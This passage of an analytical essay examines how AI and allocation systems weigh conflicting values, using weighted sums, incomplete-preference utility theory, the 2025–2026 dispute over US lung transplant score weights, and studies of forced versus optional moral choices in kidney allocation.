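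A strict priority order avoids exchange rates. The system compares options on the most important value and uses the next value only to break ties. If safety comes first, the taxi will make an hour's detour to reduce the risk of a crash by one in a billion. If it measures safety finely enough, ties will be rare, so timeliness and energy will hardly ever matter. Such an order violates continuity, because no chance of a serious loss is small enough to be worth a gain in a lower value. But it satisfies completeness, so it is no better than a weighted sum at representing a hard choice.

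*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) examines a system of this kind by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which has a separate reward for each value and ranks them in a fixed order. Knoks and Slavkovik like the separate rewards because a single reward lets an action be good in only one respect, whereas going for a run is good for your health and also uncomfortable. Separate rewards can also represent a value that another value overrides. Someone who breaks a promise to have dinner with a friend in order to save a drowning child has done the right thing, but the broken promise still explains why an apology seems called for.

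They object to the fixed order. The child's welfare matters more than the promise, but in other situations a promise can matter more than someone's welfare. If you have promised to look after a friend's children tonight, you shouldn't cancel because a neighbour would slightly enjoy your company. A system that always puts welfare first might well cancel.

A weighted sum easily handles the case of the neighbour, since a serious breach of promise can outweigh a small pleasure. But the objection also applies to weighted sums when the context changes how much a value counts. For example, a promise extracted by threats may count for nothing, but a fixed weight on keeping promises will treat it like any other promise unless the designer anticipated threats and made them an input.

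Knoks and Slavkovik's second complaint is that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues count "achievement" at the system's own task as an ethical value. Achievement never ranks first, but it can rank above some of the other values, so the system will sometimes do its job at the expense of a moral value.

Engineers also use limits, such as requiring the taxi to be as punctual as possible while keeping its average energy use within a budget. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate independence. Suppose route A earns 1 point for punctuality and uses exactly the budget, while route B earns 5 points but exceeds the budget by one unit, so the taxi prefers A. Now mix each of them half and half with a slow route that earns nothing and uses one unit less than the budget. Both mixtures stay within the budget on average, and the one with B earns 2.5 points against 0.5. The taxi now prefers the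 mixture with B, even though the same route was mixed into both, so no single reward can represent this goal.

Finally, a designer can keep the values separate and discard every option that some alternative beats on at least one value and matches or beats on the rest. The remaining options form the Pareto-efficient set. Wang cites a study by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating livers and recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance for each. They plotted the efficient policies and left the choice among them to policymakers. This method needs no weights, but it usually leaves many options, and the fact that they are efficient doesn't show that choosing among them is hard.

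### An option that no weighted sum selects

Suppose a museum has three possible policies for a fragile collection, scored from 0 to 10 on public access and on conservation:

- X (10, 0) opens everything, and the collection soon falls apart.
- Y (4, 4) is a compromise with short opening hours and dim lights.
- Z (0, 10) locks everything in a vault.

All three are Pareto-efficient, since switching from any one to another means doing worse on one of the values. Many people would choose Y.

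If access has a weight of w and conservation has a weight of 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1, then X scores 10w, Z scores 10(1 − w), and Y scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. The scores of X and Z add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and no choice of weights selects Y, the compromise. Adjusting the weights can only switch the system between X, which ruins the collection, and Z, which locks it up.

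| Rule | What it selects | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | X or Z, or a tie between them | The weights |
| Strict priority order | X if access comes first, Z if conservation does | The order |
| Highest score on the worse value | Y | That 4 for access is comparable with 4 for conservation |
| Pareto-efficient set | All three remain | Nothing about relative importance |

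The third rule in the table also gives each policy a single number, the lower of its two scores, so the failure comes from weighted sums, not from scoring in general. The failure also depends on the scales. If the museum took the square root of each score before adding, Y would get 2 + 2 = 4, while X and Z would get about 3.2 each, and equal weights would select Y. The designer's choice of scale can therefore determine which policy is selected before anyone discusses weights.

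A defender of weighted sums can reply that Y is a bad policy because tossing a coin between X and Z gives an average of (5, 5), which is better than Y on both values. This reply is convincing if the museum can actually achieve (5, 5), perhaps by opening half the rooms and putting the contents of the other half in the vault. Y is then no longer efficient, and rejecting it was right. But if the collection is a single tapestry, the coin toss leaves it either ruined or hidden from visitors. Neither outcome is (5, 5), so it's reasonable to prefer Y as a compromise.

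### Several utility functions in place of one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern already saw that their theory might work without Completeness. They mentioned a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", called it more complicated and less satisfactory, and left it there. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, took up the problem. (One theorem was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) published a correction giving stronger conditions under which it holds.)

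Aumann's approach still uses a single utility function but places fewer requirements on it. If A is better than B, A must get a higher number, and if they are equally good, they must get the same number. If neither option is better and they are not equally good, either may get the higher number.

Raz's careers show what this achieves. Section 2's two permissible rankings can each be written as scores:

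| | First utility function | Second utility function | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law with a raise | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Clarinet | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Law | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The sum is an Aumann utility. It correctly ranks law with a raise above plain law. A system that maximises the sum will choose law with a raise, which is acceptable because no available option is better. But the sum also ranks the clarinet between the two law careers, a judgment nobody made. Adding the functions with different weights would have produced a different order.

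*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) argues that an objective function can't always represent human decision-making, because people face hard choices. That is true, but a system can fail to represent someone's judgments and still never choose an option the person thinks is worse than another. The harm comes when somebody treats the scores as a ranking, for example by telling the user that the clarinet came second.

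To represent the judgments themselves, we need to keep both functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved the general result in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002). They keep transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity, and drop Completeness. Given a technical condition on the range of outcomes, there is then a set U of utility functions such that

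A is at least as good as B if and only if, for every u in U, the average of u is at least as high for A as for B.

If the functions disagree about which option is better, neither option is at least as good as the other. If the set contains only one function, the theory reduces to the ordinary one.

An engineer who can't defend a weight of exactly 0.5 might still defend a range. Suppose the museum thinks any weight on access from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable. X then scores from 3 to 7, depending on the weight, and so does Z, while Y always scores 4. No policy beats another at every weight, so none can be ruled out, including Y, the compromise. If the museum narrows the range to 0.45–0.55, X and Z both score at least 4.5 at every weight, so Y can be ruled out.

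A system can miss unbeaten options if it saves time by offering the user only the policies that are best under some reasonable weight. With the wider range, it would offer X and Z and leave out Y, although neither of them is better than Y. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, explains when this method works. For a certain class of preferences, it finds every unbeaten option as long as all mixtures of options are available too. If they aren't, it finds only the options that no mixture would beat. The utility functions must also respect every strict preference. With a weight of zero on conservation, for instance, the system would be indifferent between (10, 0) and (10, 5) and might pick the worse one.

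A set of utility functions is harder to work with than one function. Evren compares the general problem to finding the efficient outcomes for a society with infinitely many members. Using a set also often fails to narrow the options to one, so the system still needs some way to choose.

### The case for consistent prices

An economist might say that all this delicacy about weights is an illusion, because anyone who decides efficiently is using weights already.

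The argument relies on *convexity*. A set of achievable results is convex if every mixture of two achievable results is also achievable. In a convex set, each Pareto-efficient result has the highest weighted sum of the values for some set of nonnegative weights. With two values, the achievable results form a region whose outer edge bulges outwards. At any efficient point on that edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it. The slope of the line is an exchange rate between the two values, and the point is the best achievable result at that rate.

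The options for spending a large budget form a roughly convex set, because an agency can move money between programmes in small amounts. The options for allocating a single liver do not, since surgeons can't give 60 percent of it to one patient and the rest to another, although a year's supply of livers comes closer. So over a year, a health service either acts as if it had assigned weights to its values or misses a chance to get more of one value without giving up any of another.

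The waste can be large. Suppose one agency spends $10 million for each life it saves and another spends $1 million. Moving $10 million from the first to the second would save ten lives and lose one, provided that the second agency can still save lives at about the same price. This argument compares lives with lives at the same total spending and puts no price on life, so even someone who thinks that life and money can't be compared should accept it.

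Actual spending on saving lives seems very uneven. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, compared 57 lifesaving programmes and found "striking disparities" in the cost of each life saved. They also found that, within a broad range, the monetary value placed on averting a death usually made no difference to which policies came out well. This suggests that rough weights will often do. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) covered 587 American interventions. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved, and the median was $42,000.

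In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tammy Tengs and John Graham then estimated how much life is lost to this unevenness. Heart transplants, for instance, cost $158,000 for each year of life saved, while controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. According to a summary that Tengs wrote for NCPA, an American think tank, they looked at 185 interventions that together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. The same money, spent as effectively as possible, could have saved 1,230,000 years. Tengs and Graham also put the loss at 60,000 deaths a year.

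In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, the legal scholar Heinzerling objects that Graham misused these results when he called the 60,000 deaths "statistical murder" by federal regulation. One problem is that some of the regulations may never have taken effect. Heinzerling explains in a later reply that if the calculation moved money away from such programmes, nobody was spending that money in the first place. Heinzerling had asked Tengs and Graham about 79 controls on toxins and got no answer. The 60,000 figure is therefore doubtful, but the disparities that Graham and Vaupel found in 1981 don't depend on it.

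Some organisations now state openly how they weigh different kinds of benefit. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, estimates that it costs about $7,000 to avert the death of a child under five by distributing malaria nets. It uses "moral weights" to compare that with what other charities achieve. A donor who finds these weights distasteful still has to send the money somewhere, but can at least see which judgments they would have to disagree with.

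### Which weights?

The economist's argument is a good reason for a designer to care about consistency. But it shows only that some weights fit an efficient policy, not that those weights are correct or that the people who chose the policy believed in them.

Suppose the museum can mix policies by dividing up the rooms. Opening everything has the highest weighted sum when the weight on access is above 0.5, and locking everything up has the highest when it is below 0.5. Both policies are efficient, and a director who sticks to either one is consistent. We can infer from the director's choice which side of 0.5 the implied weight falls on, but the choice gives us no reason to think the weight ought to be there.

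The evidence on lifesaving has the same limitation. Its strongest part compares years of life with years of life, so it doesn't address how to trade one value for another. Even then, somebody had to choose between counting years and counting lives. Saving one 20-year-old who will live another 60 years adds more years of life than saving five 70-year-olds who will each live another ten, but it saves four fewer lives. A reallocation that looks like pure gain on one measure can therefore involve a sacrifice on the other. This is why Heinzerling says the research rests on controversial moral judgments about whose life is worth saving.

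Uneven prices can also reflect a value that the calculation left out. People who live near a phosphorus plant didn't agree to the radiation, whereas no one imposed a heart patient's disease. Perhaps society should pay more to prevent imposed harms. The economist can fairly ask how much more. The emission controls cost 34 times as much per year of life as the transplants, and anyone who defends that ratio should be willing to justify it. But the answer will be a judgment about the importance of consent, which no one can derive from the demand for consistency.

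A designer of a liver allocation system can first discard any policy that leads to more deaths, less equal access and longer journeys than some alternative. This step needs no weights, and hardly anyone will object to it. Among the remaining policies, reducing deaths means accepting less equal access or longer journeys, so somebody has to decide how much each of these matters relative to the others.

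## Weights set by a committee: the US lung transplant score

In 2024, 3,710 people joined the US waiting list for a lung transplant, while surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. When a donor's lungs become available, software scores and ranks every compatible candidate, and hospitals should get offers in that order. A transplant team can turn down an offer, but no doctor decides who comes first. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national rules. It publishes the formula and the minutes of the meetings where people argue about it, so outsiders can follow a weight in the formula from the argument over it to its effect on patients.

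### What earns points

Until 2023, candidates within 250 nautical miles of the donor were offered lungs first. In *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system on US lung transplantation*, Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) give the example of a candidate 248 miles away who would get an offer before a sicker one at 252. In March 2023 the network replaced this cutoff with the Composite Allocation Score, a weighted sum of five parts with a maximum of 100 points. The network changed the weights in May 2026.

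| Part | What earns points | Share from March 2023 | Share from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Being likely to die within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant survival | Being likely to live through the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Candidate biology | Having a blood type, height or set of antibodies that rules out many donors | 15 | 14.17 |
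| Patient access | Being under 18 (originally 20 points) or having donated an organ (originally 5) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

These shares are maximums. A *rating scale* for each part determines how much of the maximum a patient gets. For waiting-list survival, let W be the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant. The original formula, which OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out, was

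points = 25 × (25^(1 − W/365) − 1) / 24.

A patient with no days left gets all 25 points, and one expected to live the whole year gets none. A patient expected to live half the year gets only 4.2, because most of the points go to the very sickest; a straight line would give 12.5. So choosing the curve is as much a judgment about urgency as choosing the weight, though it gets much less attention.

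### Where the shares came from

The network began by collecting people's preferences. According to Valapour and colleagues, it ran several rounds of "revealed preference" analysis, which infers weights from people's choices. It also used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare attributes two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* invited the public to do the same exercise for livers.

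A participant might judge that urgency is twice as important as survival after the transplant, survival three times as important as a short journey, and urgency four times as important as a short journey. Each entry in the matrix is the ratio of the row's importance to the column's.

| | Urgency | Survival | Short journey | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
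| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Short journey | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

Each weight is the cube root of the product of the three numbers in its row, divided by the sum of the cube roots, which is 3.58. The participant's answers are slightly inconsistent, since two times three is six and the participant said four. The method allows for small inconsistencies like this one and produces the weights that best fit the answers.

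The participant can enter 1 to mean that two attributes are equally important, but there is no entry for "neither is more important, and they aren't equal", so the method records a hard choice as an ordinary ratio. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If one participant enters 4 and another enters 1/4, the usual average for ratios is 1, the same as if both had found the attributes equally important.

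The question is also hard to answer sensibly. Whether urgency is four times as important as a short journey depends on whether the journeys differ by 50 miles or 1,000, and on whether the patients differ by a week of expected life or most of a year. The rating scales determine which differences are being compared, so a participant who hasn't seen them doesn't know how their answer will affect patients' scores.

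These exercises gave biology its 15 percent and patient access most of its share. For the other three parts, the network's lung committee wanted to see the consequences first. Valapour and colleagues simulated six sets of weights ten times each, using the people on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. Under the old circles, 435 of them died waiting. Under the new score, the number of deaths depended on the weights:

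| Weight on placement efficiency | Urgency and post-transplant survival count equally | Urgency counts twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

All six did far better than the circles. The network adopted the weights that led to 260 deaths in the simulation, although doubling the relative weight of urgency would have reduced that to 231. The adopted weights gave more transplants to the people expected to live longest afterwards. The simulation can be used to estimate both effects, but not to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

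The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) found that, in early results from real patients, transplant rates had risen and deaths on the waiting list had fallen, with no loss of short-term survival after the operation. It also found that lungs were travelling further and that hospitals were more often getting them out of turn.

### The emergency vote

Organ procurement organisations recover organs from donors and offer them to hospitals. They are supposed to work down the list, but they sometimes skip ahead, for instance to place lungs quickly when the list is long, which the network calls *allocation out of sequence*. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that this practice had become more common since the new score was introduced. About 15 percent of lungs were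 allocated out of sequence in 2024, according to the minutes of the lung committee's 17 November meeting, from OPTN (2025).

HRSA thought the score had made the procurement organisations' work too complicated. The score put candidates from more hospitals, often far from the donor, near the top of each list. If nearby candidates got more points, staff would have fewer hospitals to call, shorter flights to arrange and less reason to skip anyone. HRSA pointed out that compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation a lot, but not in the West, where it had changed little.

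This is reasonable evidence, but committee members had several objections. Skipping had already begun to fall without any change to the formula. One member suggested enforcing the existing rules instead, because nobody could simulate whether new weights would make people follow the rules (OPTN 2025, minutes of 13 November). Another calculated that going through the top 20 candidates can take 11 hours however close together the hospitals are, because hospitals get an hour to answer the first notice and then half an hour for each candidate.

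A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the network's data, warned that the change could backfire. Short candidates and those with blood type O would get fewer offers through the list, so hospitals might look for other ways to find them lungs. HRSA replied that skipping also did harm, because it had affected about 90 percent of people on the waiting list and exposed the network to lawsuits. It said two months of data would show whether the new weights worked.

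On 17 November, all 12 committee members who voted chose to leave the score alone while they monitored the trend. The vice chair then asked them to name a fallback in case the Board insisted on acting. Nine chose a 15 percent weight with a steeper distance scale, and three abstained. The second vote forced a comparison, because members who did not abstain had to pick one of three changes.

Three days later the Board adopted the fallback by 30 votes to 2. The Board's minutes (OPTN, 2025) record the committee's unanimous "discomfort" and its second vote, 9 in favour and none against, which readers would take as the experts' approval if they saw only that count.

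The Board's stated reason for raising the weight was to change how procurement organisations behave, not that short journeys had become more important in themselves. Using a weight to change behaviour may be legitimate, but it needs different evidence from using one to express how much distance matters compared with urgency. If skipping doesn't fall as a result, the reason for the extra points no longer holds. In the meantime, patients who live far from donors bear much of the burden of other people's failure to follow the list.

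### What the change does to two patients

Take two invented candidates. A is sicker, B is closer to the donor, and they are otherwise alike.

| Part | A earns | B earns | A's points, before and after | B's points, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 60% | 44% | 15.0, 14.2 | 11.0, 10.4 |
| Post-transplant survival | 50% | 50% | 12.5, 11.8 | 12.5, 11.8 |
| Candidate biology | 40% | 40% | 6.0, 5.7 | 6.0, 5.7 |
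| Patient access | 0% | 0% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Placement efficiency | 20% | 55% | 2.0, 3.0 | 5.5, 8.3 |
| Total (from unrounded parts) | | | **35.5, 34.6** | **35.0, 36.1** |

Under the old weights, A's greater urgency was worth 4 points and B's shorter distance was worth 3.5, so A got the first offer. Under the new weights, those advantages are worth about 3.8 and 5.3 points, so B gets it. B moves ahead once the weight on placement efficiency passes about 11.3 percent.

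The extra five points must be taken from other parts of the score, and cutting them all in proportion is only one way to do it. At the meeting on 13 November, someone suggested taking the points from post-transplant survival, in the hope of avoiding extra deaths on the waiting list. B would still come first, but the choice matters more to other patients, such as a short candidate with blood type O, who lost some of the points meant to make up for having fewer suitable donors.

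Suppose that 10 and 15 percent are both reasonable weights. Then one reasonable ranking places A higher and another places B higher, so on Rabinowicz's account the two are on a par. The score still puts one of them first, and the list doesn't show the hospital that a slightly different weight would have reversed the order.

The example keeps each patient's percentage for distance fixed, but the Board also changed the scale that produces those percentages, and this matters more than the five points. Under the old scale, a candidate 400 nautical miles from the donor earned 84 percent of the placement points and one 1,000 miles away earned 72 percent. Under the new scale, they earn 85 percent and 25 percent. The gap between them has grown from 1.3 points to 9, whereas the new weight with the old scale would have increased it to only 1.9.

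It's easier to judge such a gap in days than in points. Suppose that the candidate at 400 miles can expect to live the whole of the next year without a transplant, and that the candidate at 1,000 miles is sicker but otherwise identical. How much sicker must the more distant one be to come first? OPTN's formulas give these answers:

| Weight and distance scale | The more distant candidate comes first if they can expect to live less than |
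|---|---|
| Old weight, old scale | 275 days |
| New weight, old scale | 244 days |
| New weight, new scale | 102 days |

Most of the change comes from the curve. The committee knew that curves could have this effect, and its vice chair had worried that a steep one would push the system back towards the old circles. But the resolution that the Board passed gives the new percentage without the curve, and many of the public comments that followed were about the "five points". If the Board had seen the table's figures in days, its members might still have voted the same way, but they would have understood much better what they were voting for.

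### The comments of 2026

In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups wrote to HRSA and the network to ask when the public would have a say and why the Board had overridden its experts. The new weights took effect on 7 May, according to the network's monitoring plan. The comment period ran from 20 May to 3 July, according to the Board minutes (OPTN, 2026), so the public could object only after the change had begun to affect who got lungs.

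Many people objected on the comment page for OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, wrote that the score already disadvantages older patients with scarred lungs because they can expect to live fewer years after a transplant. They added that hospitals unwilling to fly far can already filter out distant offers. Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a laboratory that tests whether donors and recipients match, could find no modelling of patients whose antibodies rule out most donors. These patients need offers from a wide area, and they lost points for biology just as the score began to penalise distance more heavily.

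Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution of the network, made the most detailed case. In September 2023 the network had raised the points for patients with blood type O, after finding that the new score had hurt them, and the 2025 change removed some of those points. Sinha argued that nobody had modelled the combined effect. If the Board insisted on 15 percent, Sinha would take all five points from the 20 reserved for children, arguing that no adult could overcome even a 15-point advantage. That claim is too strong. Urgency alone can be worth 25 points, so an adult close to death could overtake a child in a stable condition.

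Sinha also pointed out that the Board called the change an emergency but took about six months to implement it. The network may have needed that time to reprogram the system, but it could have collected comments during it.

LifeLink of Florida, an organ procurement organisation, accepted that the Board had the authority to decide, but thought it should explain why it departed from the committee's advice. LifeLink's director, Darren Lahrman, signed the comment and is also a member of the Board.

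The dispute was still open in the summer. Neither the July agenda (OPTN, 2026) nor the Board's agenda for 20 August (OPTN, 2026) includes a vote on the lung policy. The August agenda includes a separate policy on out-of-sequence offers, which the Board was preparing to send out for comment in September. Under the original resolution, the emergency change expires in May 2027, 12 months after it took effect, unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it first.

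Judging whether it worked will be hard. At a Board meeting in June, a member asked for a public dashboard showing skipping separately for each organ, and HRSA's data lead said it was still in development (OPTN, 2026). A further fall in skipping wouldn't prove much, because skipping was already falling before the vote. The monitoring plan helps a little by treating August 2025 to May 2026, when skipping had come under scrutiny but the weights hadn't changed, as a separate period.

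### What trade-off curves can settle

The 2020 liver study by Bertsimas and colleagues shows how to narrow such a dispute without agreeing on weights. Its trade-off curves join the Pareto-efficient policies, so policymakers can drop any proposal that lies off the curve, unless it has some merit the graph leaves out. They then need to argue only about how much extra travel to accept for fewer deaths.

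The lung committee's simulations allow a rough version of this. The members looked at three new distance scales, each with its own weight:

- With the first scale and a weight of 18 percent, the median number of hospitals among the top 25 places fell from 16 to 14, and deaths on the waiting list stayed about level.
- With the second scale and a weight of 15 percent, the number of hospitals also fell to 14. Deaths rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and children lost the least.
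- With the third scale and a weight of 10 percent, the number of hospitals fell only to 15, and the rise in deaths was more noticeable.

All three options shortened the typical journey by about 100 miles. The third is therefore worse than the second on hospitals and deaths and no better on travel, and nobody voted for it. The simulations can't eliminate either the second option, which has shorter journeys, or changing nothing, which probably has slightly fewer deaths. The committee and the Board disagreed about which of these two to choose.

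Which policies the curve eliminates depends on what goes on the axes. In Valapour and colleagues' simulations, about 81 percent of lungs would have needed a flight under the old circles, against 69 to 79 percent under the new score. The circles also led to more deaths, so they are worse on both measures. But the median distance rose under the new score, so if the graph shows median distance instead of flights, the circles are better on one of the two measures. Bertsimas and colleagues' method postpones the argument about weights, but someone has to choose the measures first.

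### Who should set a weight, and how

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone can't settle what it means for a system to be safe or ethical. Developers face hard choices at every stage, from stating the problem to putting the system into use. The people affected therefore need ways to dissent throughout, and deliberation should be a goal of AI safety as well as a means to it.

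The lung dispute fits this description. People disagreed about whether the problem was the formula or its enforcement, whether the number of hospitals near the top of the list was a good measure of complexity, and how many extra deaths would be too many. They also expressed plenty of dissent, through the committee's vote, letters from patient groups, and public comments. The change took effect anyway, and LifeLink was still asking for the Board's reasons in July.

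So a channel for dissent isn't enough, and Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz leave open how much weight dissent should have, such as whether 12 specialists should be able to block 30 directors. A veto would protect patients from hasty changes, but it would also keep whatever formula is in force, and the 10 percent weight was itself a contestable choice. A more modest rule, requiring whoever sets a new weight to publish an answer to the main objections before it takes effect, would have helped here, and the Board had nearly six months to write one.

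Kozlovski, whose example of the accountant and the musician appeared earlier, brings Chang's idea of parity into *value-sensitive design*. In this approach, designers find out whom a technology will affect and what those people value, and try to build those values in from the start. But if two designs are on a par, no amount of this research will show that one is better. The designers then have to commit to one, and they should be able to say that they are doing so.

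The Board would have been more honest if it had said that 10 and 15 percent were both defensible and that it was committing itself to 15. But a designer can't use parity to decide when to stop looking for a better answer. Much of the lung dispute was about facts, such as whether the new weights would reduce skipping and how many more people would die waiting. Until someone settles these questions, it's too early to conclude that the two weights are on a par.

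It's also unclear whose commitment counts. Raz's chooser lives with the result of committing to the clarinet, but the Board commits thousands of patients to a formula, including some who would have received lungs under the previous one. Kozlovski's approach can explain why the Board may choose between two defensible weights, but not, on its own, why those patients should accept the choice. An expiry date is a partial remedy, because the Board must then defend the weight again, with evidence about what happened to the patients ranked under it.

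## Weights learned from people's choices

The public exercises behind the lung score asked people how many times more important one attribute was than another, which few people have ever thought about. An easier method is to have them pick one option from each of several pairs, then calculate which weights would best explain their picks.

Developers train chatbots using people's choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes how a language model writes two answers, a person says which is better, and developers train a second model to predict such choices. They then use its predictions to retrain the first model. Researchers have tried similar methods for self-driving cars and for allocating donated kidneys. The question is usually a *forced comparison*, in which the person must pick one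 of the two options.

### How picks become scores

The standard model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that each option has a score s. A person comparing A with B picks A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if A is ahead by 1, and 95 percent if A is ahead by 3.

In studies of kidney allocation, a patient's score is usually a weighted sum of features. Suppose patient A would live another 20 years and has no dependents, while B would live another 10 and has one. If the weights are 0.1 for each year and 0.8 for each dependent, A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.8, so the model predicts that people will pick A 55 percent of the time. Researchers estimate the weights by finding those that make the collected choices most probable. The weights imply an exchange rate, here eight years of life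 for one dependent, even though participants were never asked to state one.

Like any single set of scores, the model can't represent a hard choice. Suppose Raz's chooser answers each question 100 times and picks at random whenever neither career seems better. The best-fitting scores then predict the following:

| Comparison | Actual picks | Picks the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Law with a raise against law | 100 to 0 | 82 to 18 |
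| Law with a raise against the clarinet | 50 to 50 | 68 to 32 |
| The clarinet against law | 50 to 50 | 68 to 32 |

The model places the clarinet halfway between the two law careers, although the chooser never ranked it there. Collecting more answers won't help, because the proportions will stay the same. If the chooser always decides in the same way when they can't rank the options, perhaps by picking whatever their parents would like, the model will treat that habit as a strong preference.

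### When people may decline to choose

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when people don't have to choose between two options. They showed people 15 pairs of invented patients, giving each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children, and asked who should get the only available kidney. One group could also answer "flip a coin". In every pair, both groups gave more votes to the same patient, whom we call the majority patient.

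| Group | Votes for the majority patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 people who could choose the coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| 60 people who had to pick a patient | 751 | 149 | – |

The group that had to choose gave the majority patients 83 percent of its votes. Counting each coin answer from the other group as half a vote for each patient gives the majority patients 718.5 of 930 votes, or 77 percent. McElfresh and colleagues calculated that chance would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred times. This is evidence against the common assumption among researchers that people decline to choose only when the options are about equally good, because such people would pick at random if they had to choose. Discarding the coin answers doesn't match the 83 percent either, since it gives the majority patients 89 percent. If the groups were otherwise alike,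 about 71 percent of the coin answers would have gone to the majority patient if people had been required to choose.

The statistical test somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats 15 answers from one person as if they came from 15 people. But the results on some individual questions are hard to attribute to chance. On one question, 35 of the 62 people chose the coin, 22 chose one patient and 5 chose the other. The forced group split 54 to 6 on the same pair. In a Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two patients' scores is 2.2 points using the forced votes, 1.5 if the coin answers are discarded, and 0.6 if they are counted as half votes. So the weights a system learns can depend heavily on how its designers treat indecision, even when the same patient scores higher each time.

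McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people have to choose, they overwhelmingly give the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. They evidently notice the difference but don't think it should decide who gets a kidney. A system that learns from the forced choices will treat this tie-breaker as a weight and put the heavier drinker second every time.

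Choosing to flip a coin doesn't prove that a choice was hard in the sense of the small-improvement test, because the person may think the patients are equally deserving or may not want to be responsible for the decision. To find out, researchers could add a year to one patient's life expectancy and see whether people stop choosing the coin. McElfresh and colleagues confusingly cite Chang's "possibility of parity" for cases in which the difference between the options is too small to notice. In Chang's sense, two options can be on a par even when their differences are large and obvious.

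In a second survey, which used random pairs of patients, 106 people chose the coin at least once. McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations of their indecision. The theory that people decline to choose when the options are nearly equal fitted best for 29 of them, and the theory that people decline when both patients are good candidates fitted best for 22. The theory that people decline unless one patient is better on every feature fitted best for nobody. This is some evidence that conflict between values doesn't explain most coin answers, but this theory is a very demanding version of that explanation, since it implies that someone will be undecided whenever the patient who would live 20 years longer also drinks slightly more.

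### The same question on another day

Forced answers can also change from one day to the next. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) asked new participants forced-choice questions about who should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six of the questions throughout, swapping the patients' positions on the screen to make the repetition less noticeable. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included.

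On the three repeated questions where almost everyone agreed, people picked their own usual patient at least 99 percent of the time. On the three controversial ones, the average fell to between 85.8 and 87.9 percent. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 59 percent over 20 repeats, because the measure counts whichever patient came up more often. Only 5 of the 52 people chose the same patient every time on all six questions.

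People wavered more when the model gave the two patients similar scores, and they took longer over answers that went against their usual pick. A Bradley-Terry model predicts this for nearly equal options. But we would also expect people to waver over hard choices, so the instability doesn't show whether the options were nearly equal or the choice was hard.

Pooling everyone's answers also hides disagreement between people. In one controversial pair, the group picked the first patient 52.9 percent of the time, so a model fitted to the pooled answers would give the two patients almost the same score. Yet the average participant gave the same answer about six times out of seven, so the nearly even split came mainly from disagreement between participants rather than from individual indecision.

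Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 people in the United States to compare three pairs of patients each and explain their reasoning aloud. Two of the pairs came from the unstable questions that Boerstler and colleagues had identified. Six people expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and four changed their minds during the conversation. Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't represent. For example, some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, when they thought dialysis became dangerous, and others cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many.

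One participant had to choose between 10 more years for a patient with a dependent and 20 more years for a patient without one. The participant talked about the difference between leaving behind a child and leaving behind a young adult, and then said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A forced comparison would record only which patient the participant picked.

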